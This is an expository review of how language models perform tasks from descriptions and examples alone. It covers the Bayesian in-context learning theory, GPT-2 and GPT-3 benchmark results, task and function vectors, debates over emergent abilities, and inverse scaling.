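The formula holds for any mixture of tasks, so it cannot by itself show that language models work this way. Xie and colleagues prove a more specific theorem, and it concerns examples instead of descriptions. They illustrate it with a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines. Real biographies usually go from name to nationality to occupation and seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable as ordinary text. The theorem gives conditions under which the model infers the right concept anyway.

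The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each, and here the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. The other main assumptions are:

- The language model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is among those in the pretraining distribution, and no concept has a prior probability of zero.
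- The separator between examples, such as a line break, does not strongly favour a wrong concept.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text after a separator would start.
- The right concept gives every token and every move between states a probability above zero.

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is exp(n × r(θ)), where r(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r(θ) converges to a negative value, this weight shrinks exponentially. That happens if the tokens within each example provide more evidence against the wrong concept than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel out. If this holds for every wrong concept, the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples approaches infinity. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

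A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the theorem does not cover it. The general idea may apply even better to descriptions, since "in French" followed by a translation is natural text with no unnatural joins. But this is an argument by analogy, and the proof does not explain how a model would infer a task from a sentence about it.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. They failed when the training text had only one concept or when its tokens followed one another at random. They also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as the theory would predict if prompting can only select among concepts learned in training.

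### Finding a skill or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues tried to test whether GPT-3 could go beyond selection, using puzzles that were unlikely to appear on the web. Each puzzle was a distorted word, and the model had to restore it. For example, "lyinevitab" is "inevitably" with its letters cycled, and "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" is "succession" with random insertions. The few-shot prompts contained 100 solved examples. The table gives the percentage of words that the largest model restored:

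| Puzzle | Description only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycled letters | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Random insertions | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reversed words | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could rarely solve the word puzzles from a description and had probably not seen them in training. They could not confirm that the puzzles were absent from the training data. The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model can fail at a task it knows if the description does not make the task clear to it. One example raised accuracy on random insertions from 8% to 45%, and a single example seems too little to teach a procedure from scratch.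 The gains from further examples could come from learning or from better recognition of the task. Even 100 examples did not help with reversed words, so examples could not supply the missing ability. The puzzles were especially hard for GPT-3 because it processes tokens, not individual letters.

Arithmetic is a clearer case of a description failing to bring out a skill the model already had. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on questions such as "What is 24 plus 18?" It answered 1.6% of them correctly with no examples and 88.2% with two. Two examples are too few to teach addition, so GPT-J must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

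In the same experiment, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with "#", so that GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. Accuracy with two examples fell from 88.2% to 7.8%, and sixteen examples raised it only to 26.2%. The word "plus" therefore raised accuracy far more than fourteen extra examples did, as one would expect if it pointed to a skill that the model had learned in connection with that word.

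Selecting a known skill and learning a new one may overlap. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying and reordering. Removing random punctuation from a word might be one such new combination. GPT-3's results are compatible with this suggestion, but they are weak evidence that a prompt can teach a wholly unfamiliar skill.

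### Familiar and unfamiliar material

If pretraining supplies the skills, a model should do better on material that appears more often in its training text. Razeghi and colleagues could check this because GPT-J's training set, the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appeared in it and compared GPT-J's accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with its accuracy on the rarest tenth, though even the rarest tenth appeared millions of times. On multiplication with two examples in the prompt, GPT-J's overall accuracy was 35.9%, and it was 77.6 percentage points more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones. With no examples, overall accuracy was only 5.4%, but the gap was still 18.0 points.

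A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. How often a number appears in the training data may not explain the whole gap, because round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply, and the experiment did not change how often any number appeared in training.

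*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three models, each with 3.36 billion weights and trained on 60 billion tokens from a different collection of web text. The models answered the easier ARC science questions with no examples. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, scored 73.7%, compared with 70.2% for DCLM and 60.8% for C4. The models scored higher when the word frequencies in their training collection better fitted the words in the test. All three collections contained at least 99.98% of the test's vocabulary, so they differed in how often those words appeared. But educational pages also contain more science and more explanations, and comparing three collections can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of content.

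### Representations of tasks inside the network

If a model infers a task from its prompt, some part of the network should represent that task. GPT models process text in layers, and each layer updates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector could represent a task. Their prompts contained examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a new input and an arrow. They ran the model with a dummy input, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The model could now get the task only from that vector, which it had computed without seeing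 "Corn". Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

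Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such representations to particular attention heads. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran a model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and averaged the output of each head.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the prompts uninformative, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts.
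3. They measured how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer, and selected the heads with the largest average effect across all the tasks.
4. They added together the selected heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

For GPT-J, this procedure used 10 of 448 heads. Todd and colleagues then gave the model an input with no examples or description and added the function vector about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the questions that each model could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brought out.

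The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers must complete, rather than containing the answer itself.

More recent papers found limits to these results. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors became less effective when the question format or language changed. Vectors from a different set of heads generalized better but had smaller effects and could not start a task from a bare input. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing the network's activity at one position did not transfer the task, even where a separate program could identify the task from that activity. A single vector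 is therefore unlikely to be the whole representation of a task, particularly when answers are longer, since Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers.

### Whether descriptions and examples have the same effect

These vectors all came from examples, but Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Where the earlier method used shuffled examples, they used text of similar length and probability that said nothing about the task. Adding the resulting vectors to an input with no instructions or examples raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A model can therefore condense a written description into a vector that helps it perform the task when the description is absent.

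Descriptions and examples worked mostly through different attention heads. The 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, and four in Llama 3.1 with eight billion. Adding the vectors from both kinds of prompt usually worked better than adding either alone. Part of this gain may come from the stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some tests.

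The vectors from instructions were much more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models, while examples worked well in both. Vectors from tuned models could also improve some of the corresponding base models. Those base models could already perform the task but were worse at inferring it from an instruction.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more overlap by looking for a different kind of head. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembled and kept the heads whose words described the task. For questions about capitals, some heads gave "cities" and "towns", and for antonyms some gave "opposite" and "reverse". In the tuned eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Copying their activity from either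 kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect.

The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues selected them by the meaning of their top words. Descriptions and examples seem to use some of the same mechanisms and some different ones, but how much they share is uncertain. Yang and colleagues used a fairly loose test, counting a head if one of its top ten words was on a list of suitable terms for at least 10% of the prompts, and they mainly studied tasks that a word or two can describe.

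Their results also resemble the Bayesian account. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active task heads or the strength of their output, and strengthening these heads made some failed prompts work. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise models both examples in the prompt and direct changes to a network's activity as ways of shifting the network's belief about a hidden concept.

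Tasks can also compete, as they do in the formula. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", where the intended answer was the car's producer, Dodge. North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so the second example fits either task, and the model answered with the car's country, "America". Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the heads for naming a producer and strengthened those for naming a country.

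## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did from descriptions alone

The first GPT model, from 2018, was a starting point for fine-tuning, and most of the paper about it concerns fine-tuned results. But Radford and colleagues also wanted to know why pretraining helped so much. They already had the idea behind GPT-2, that predicting text can teach a model tasks, so they tried four tasks without fine-tuning:

- To judge the sentiment of a text, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word.
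- To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they checked whether its average log-probability per token was above a threshold.
- To answer exam questions about a passage, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.
- To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate and picked the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

Performance on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining. The paper shows the results only as curves, scaled between random guessing and the best trained model, so it gives no accuracies. The word "very" was the closest thing to a task description in these tests, since the other methods compared the probabilities of ordinary text.

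### GPT-2 and "TL;DR:"

GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. Its summarisation test gives the clearest evidence about task descriptions, because Radford and colleagues ran it with and without one. The description was "TL;DR:", which they added after each news article from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-2 generated 100 tokens, choosing each at random from the two most probable, and the researchers used the first three sentences as the summary.

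They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. One version counts shared words, another counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and a third looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The table shows the average of the three:

| Method | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Bottom-Up Sum, the best trained system | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
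| An older type of trained neural network | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

Removing the cue lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points. The model and the articles were the same in both conditions, so the drop shows that a few characters of text can make a model attempt a particular task. Without the cue, nothing in the input indicated that the article should be summarized rather than continued. GPT-2 still scored 15 points, presumably because a continuation shares names and other words with a summary.

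The summaries were poor, though. GPT-2 beat three random sentences from the article by only 0.4 points, and the random sentences did better on pairs of adjacent words, by 8.63 to 8.27. Copying the article's first three sentences, which requires no model, scored ten points higher than GPT-2. The cue led GPT-2 to produce text that looked like a summary, but the text often concentrated on the last part of the article or got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash.

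### GPT-2's other tests

GPT-2 did much better at reading comprehension. CoQA consists of conversations in which one person asks another about a passage, so a question may be as short as "Why?" The prompt contained the passage, the conversation so far and "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 F1, which here measures word overlap between its answers and the reference answers. This equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. The best trained system, based on BERT, was approaching the human score of 89.

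However, the prompt included earlier questions and answers from the conversation, so GPT-2 had examples of suitable answers even though no one had added any from other passages. GPT-2 also seemed to rely on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

GPT-2's results on translation and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, are few-shot because the prompts contained solved examples. It scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs.

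On Natural Questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% of questions correctly, while systems that could look up documents got between 30% and 50%. The model correctly named the author of *On the Origin of Species* but answered "Montana" when asked which state forms Montana's western boundary. The questions are hard without a search engine. One of the paper's authors, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, got 14 of 100 right, or 17 counting three he felt he should have got.

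GPT-2 did best on tasks that needed no description. In the Children's Book Test, a system chooses the missing word in a passage from ten candidates. GPT-2 got 93.3% of common nouns right, up from a previous best of 85.7%, by choosing the candidate that made the text most probable. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, it scored 70.7%, seven points above the previous best. But Radford and colleagues judged its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

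### GPT-3 beside trained systems

GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets in their zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings, without fine-tuning it. For comparison, they listed the best results they could find from systems that had trained on labelled examples of each task. Here are six of the tests:

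| Test | Measure | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions | % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| CoQA: conversations about a passage | F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | % correct | 14.6 | 23.0 | 36.6 |
| DROP: reading with counting and arithmetic | F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h: high-school English exams | % correct | 45.5 | 45.9 | 90.0 |
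| English to French translation | BLEU | 25.2 | 28.3 | 45.6 |

The trained systems differ from row to row. The TriviaQA score comes from T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights that also had to answer from memory. The Natural Questions score comes from a version of T5-11B given extra pretraining in recalling facts. The CoQA score comes from a 2019 system for conversational questions, the DROP score from a relative of BERT adapted to handle numbers, and the RACE-h score from Nvidia's Megatron-LM project. The translation system was trained partly on extra sentence pairs made by machine-translating ordinary text, a method called back-translation.

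GPT-3's lead on TriviaQA depends on which model it is compared with. It beat the standard T5-11B by 14.2 points, but it beat the version with extra training, which scored 60.5%, by only 3.8. GPT-3 also had 16 times as many weights as T5-11B, and a larger model can store more facts. The result therefore shows that a description can get a great deal of knowledge out of a very large model, but not that describing a task works better than training the same model on it, because nobody had fine-tuned GPT-3.

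The prompts varied in how fully they described the task. For TriviaQA, the prompt was just "Q:", the question and "A:". For translation, it was a question asking for the French translation of a sentence. The sample prompts for CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 (another reading test) and the middle-school part of RACE include earlier questions about the same passage with their answers, so the same qualification applies to these scores as to GPT-2's on CoQA.

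### Tasks that resemble ordinary text

GPT-3 came closest to systems trained for a specific task when the right answer was also a natural continuation of the prompt. One item in COPA, a test of cause and effect, begins "My body cast a shadow over the grass because" and offers the endings "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". A model that predicts text well should give the first ending a higher probability, whether or not it identifies the sentence as a test item. GPT-3 got 91.0% of COPA items right with no examples in the prompt, compared with 94.8% for the best system trained for the task.

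The same held for ReCoRD, in which a system reads a news story and chooses the name that completes a statement about it. Brown and colleagues wrote out the statement with each name and took the version to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. GPT-3 scored 90.2%, compared with 92.5% for the best trained system. The gap was wider on choosing endings for short stories. GPT-3 scored 83.2% on StoryCloze, against 91.8% for a trained system based on BERT, and 78.9% on HellaSwag, against 85.6%.

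PIQA asks questions about everyday physical tasks, such as applying sealant to wood. GPT-3 scored about 81%, higher than the best trained system's 79.4%, though the result is less certain because some test questions may have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 also did fairly well on analogies from an American college entrance exam, such as "lull is to trust as cajole is to compliance". With no examples, it chose the right pair 53.7% of the time, compared with 57% for the average applicant and 20% for guessing.

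GPT-3 also did well at answering from memory on TriviaQA, where it only had to complete a question with a short answer. CoQA suits GPT-3 because the answer is usually in the passage and the prompt already contains a conversation to continue. GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 on CoQA, 26 points above GPT-2's score from the year before.

### Comparing two sentences

GPT-3 did badly at comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, a system has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The prompt gave the two sentences, followed by a question, such as whether "outfitter" was "used in the same way in the two sentences above". With no examples, GPT-3 scored 0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so its answers must almost always have been in the wrong form. With 32 examples it scored 49.4%, which suggests that the examples fixed the form but GPT-3 still could not do the task. Several other wordings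 of the prompt did not help much.

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the text describes a Scottish politician who works with a cabinet secretary, and the claim is that he swears she is his best friend. The right answer is "Neither". With no examples, GPT-3 got 34.6% of the first set of questions right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The best system trained for the task got 73.8%. On CB, a similar three-way test, GPT-3 scored 46.4%, compared with 83.6% for a fine-tuned BERT.

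Brown and colleagues suggest that processing text in only one direction may be part of the problem. Unlike BERT, GPT-3 processes the first sentence without access to the second. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation. The first GPT also processed text from left to right, but Radford and colleagues fine-tuned it to 82.1% on MultiNLI, another three-way test of implication. ANLI is harder because its questions were chosen to defeat existing systems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the MultiNLI result shows that a much smaller left-to-right model could learn to compare sentences from labelled examples.

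COPA, ReCoRD, WiC and CB all belong to SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. GPT-3's best-known result is its average of 71.8 on this collection, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. That result is few-shot, with 32 solved examples in the prompt for each task. On the development set, the part of the data used for testing during development, GPT-3 averaged 73.2 few-shot and 58.2 with no examples. The zero on WiC explains some of the difference, since a score of 50% there would have raised the zero-shot average to about 64.5, which is still below BERT's score.

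### What one example added

As with the word puzzles, a low zero-shot score may mean that GPT-3 lacked the skill or only that the prompt did not make the task clear. The gain from adding a single example helps distinguish between these two explanations.

On two-digit addition questions such as "What is 98 plus 45?", GPT-3 got 76.9% right with no examples and 99.6% with one, so it evidently could already add two-digit numbers. On two-digit multiplication, one example raised accuracy only from 19.8% to 27.4%, and 50 examples raised it to 29.2%. The prompts had the same format as those for addition, so the remaining multiplication errors were probably due to a lack of skill.

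On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. Since 64 questions and answers cannot supply the facts needed for hundreds of others, GPT-3 must have already stored most of the answers it gave. Without examples, it correctly answered only about a third of the questions it could have answered. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in training.

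Answer style probably matters on Natural Questions too. One sample item asks who played Tess in the television series *Touched by an Angel*. The listed answer gives the actress's full birth name and her dates of birth and death before the name she is known by, Della Reese. A model that wrote only "Della Reese" would not match this text exactly. The sample item for TriviaQA lists many accepted versions of Marcel Duchamp's name, including his pseudonym "R. Mutt". GPT-3's score on Natural Questions rose from 14.6% to 29.9% with 64 examples but stayed below the trained system's 36.6%, so the format was not the only difficulty. The questions also tend to ask about fine details from Wikipedia.

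In translation, one example raised GPT-3's score by an average of more than 7 BLEU, but the gain varied greatly with the language and the direction:

| Direction | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
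| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

In the last row, GPT-3 was given one example and translated Romanian into English almost as well as a system trained on 608,000 labelled examples. One sentence pair is too little to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must have been able to read it already, and the zero-shot score of 19.9 greatly understated that ability. For translation into Romanian, the score stayed at around 21 even with 64 examples, perhaps partly because GPT-3 used GPT-2's way of splitting text into tokens, which suited English.

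The example may not account for all of these gains, because the prompt format also changed. The zero-shot prompt asked for a translation in words, while the one-example prompt contained no question and put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. A different zero-shot wording might have closed some of the gap. The trained scores for French to English and German to English are also suspiciously low, and Brown and colleagues doubted that they were the true best results.

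When the prompt was the opening sentence of a news article, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies instead of the rest of the article. Putting three earlier articles in the prompt solved this problem.

### Reading in several steps

Examples helped much less with difficult reading. A typical DROP question asks how long a French missionary stayed in New France before first going home, given that he travelled there in 1625 and was back in France from 1629 to 1633. A system has to find the two relevant dates, ignore the third and subtract. GPT-3 could do simple subtraction, but here it also had to choose the right numbers and answer without writing out any steps. Its F1 rose from 23.6 with no examples to 34.3 with one and 36.5 with 20. The first example probably clarified that the answer should be short, but even with 20 examples GPT-3 scored more than 50 points below the trained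 system.

On the RACE-h exam questions, the first example barely helped GPT-3. It got 45.5% right with no examples, 45.9% with one and 46.8% with several, about half the trained system's 90.0%. GPT-3 chose from four options, so answers in the wrong form can't explain the low scores. Either its reading comprehension was too weak or comparing the probabilities of the options was a poor way to measure it.

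QuAC combines hard reading with an unusual format in which a "student" asks questions about a text that only the "teacher" can see, and the teacher replies with extracts from it. GPT-3 scored 41.5 F1 with no examples and 44.3 with five, compared with 74.4 for the best trained system. Even with five examples, it was 13 points below an early trained baseline. GPT-3 did better on SQuAD 2.0, where a system has to recognise when a question has no answer in the passage. It scored 59.5 with no examples, 65.4 with one and 69.8 with more, though the best trained system reached 93.0.

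Current models do far better than GPT-3 on such tests, and most of the tests described here are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. But today's models have usually had instruction tuning, and many reason at length before answering, so their scores are little help in judging how well a model can perform a task from a description after pretraining alone.

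## How performance depends on model size and on reasoning before the answer

GPT-3 did far better than GPT-2, but it was trained on different text as well as being larger. The smaller versions that each team trained alongside its main model give clearer evidence about the effect of size.

### Size curves for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion weights. They describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the weights adds roughly the same amount to the score. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a long passage, the four models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. A doubling added about six points between the two smallest models and three between the two largest, so the pattern is only approximate. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many Natural Questions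 correctly as the smallest, but the rise was only from about 0.8% to 4.1%, and the prompts included solved examples, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with size, and scores with examples in the prompt rose faster. The average hides large differences between tasks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is in BLEU:

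| Test | Examples in the prompt | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | None | 33.7 | 54.7 | 70.9 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag | 20 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | None | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | None | 1.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 5.5 | 19.6 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
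| Romanian to English | None | 2.1 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 19.9 |
| Romanian to English | 1 | 0.6 | 26.3 | 35.6 | 38.6 |

On HellaSwag, examples made almost no difference at any model size. On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grew with model size, from 4 points to 27. In translation without an example, the model with 6.7 billion weights scored 8.3, about half as much as the one with 2.7 billion, and the largest model did no better than the second largest. With one example, the translation score rose with each increase in size. The larger models were evidently better at translating but no better at recognising from the zero-shot prompt that they should translate. Changes in description-only scores with model size therefore reflect both the ability to do the task and the ability to recognise it, which need not improve together.

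Few-shot arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The 13-billion-weight model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-weight model got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Even without examples, it clearly outperformed every smaller model given examples. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, so memorisation doesn't explain these results. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also looked like failed calculations.

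On some tasks that compare two sentences, performance did not improve with model size until the largest model. On ANLI, every smaller model scored about 33%, the same as guessing, even with examples. Given examples, the largest model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best trained system on the third and last set of questions. On RTE, where the model only has to judge whether one sentence implies another, the largest model was the only one that convincingly beat chance in any setting.

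### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One of their examples is WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. PaLM beat chance on WiC once Google increased its size from 62 billion to 540 billion weights, although it reads only from left to right, as GPT-3 does. Brown and colleagues had suggested training a model that reads in both directions.

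The same ability can appear at different model sizes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion weights, and its Chinchilla, with only 70 billion, both did much better. The two models used similar amounts of computation in training, so Chinchilla must have processed far more text per weight.

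Most of this evidence is few-shot, and results from descriptions alone were less impressive. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe a 2023 study in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families, including GPT-3 and Llama, on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Berti and colleagues doubt that this result applies to newer models, which have improved greatly.

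### How steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that an exact-match test gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

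accuracy = p^L.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each of four models is ten times the size of the last, and the answers have five tokens:

| Model | Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| C | 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| D | 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

Each step improves the model by the same amount per token, but accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A small test makes the curve look even sharper. On 100 questions, model A has a 78% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability.

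Multiple-choice scores can fail to show progress even when the answer is a single letter. Suppose a question has two options and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 40% to 49%. The model's score doesn't change, but a further rise to 51% makes its answer correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two examples in the prompt. They kept the models' answers but scored them by the number of tokens that would have to change to match the correct answer. Under this score, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping suddenly. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.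 For Google's LaMDA models, emergence on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Uneven spacing between model sizes can also exaggerate a jump in performance. According to figures in Berti and colleagues' survey, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Accuracy rose much more in the second step, but that step also increased model size about 13-fold, while the first roughly doubled it.

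### Whether any sudden gains are real

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation because it did not show why accuracy then rose sharply or at what model size it would.

Berti and colleagues criticise the replacement metric. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting tokens may give a lot of credit for bad arithmetic. They also cite tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit.

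*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers evidence that some jumps in performance still appear when the metric changes. Berti and colleagues summarise its experiments, which tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training. On tests such as MMLU, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, after which performance rose quickly, even under continuous metrics. The loss predicted performance largely regardless of model size. If this is right, extra weights help mainly by making the model better at predicting text, and more training can have the same effect.

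Chance also affects when a jump appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point. At some sizes, the networks split into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers than they saw in training and those that had not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network per size, as is usual, may see a sudden jump or a smooth curve depending on luck.

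The same researchers also tested MMLU, using Qwen2.5 models whose final layers they had reset at random before further training. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the 80 versions with half a billion weights again formed two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher. The jump here came mostly from learning the answer format. GPT-3's zero on WiC probably also reflected answers in the wrong form.

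The metric objection explains the arithmetic results well, though it probably doesn't explain every case. It also gives researchers a reason to measure probabilities when forecasting what a larger model will do. Even where the objection holds, the jump in exact-match accuracy matters to users, because someone who needs a correct total gains little from a model that usually gets four out of five digits right.

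### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better*, described eleven such tasks from a public contest. In several, the task description conflicts with familiar text. One prompt gives an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then begins the quote with "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish the proverb with "fonder". Another prompt redefines π as 462 and includes a question about its first digit, to which larger models were more likely to answer 3. In the Bayesian account, the instruction and the well-known text favor different continuations, and a larger model has learned the text better.

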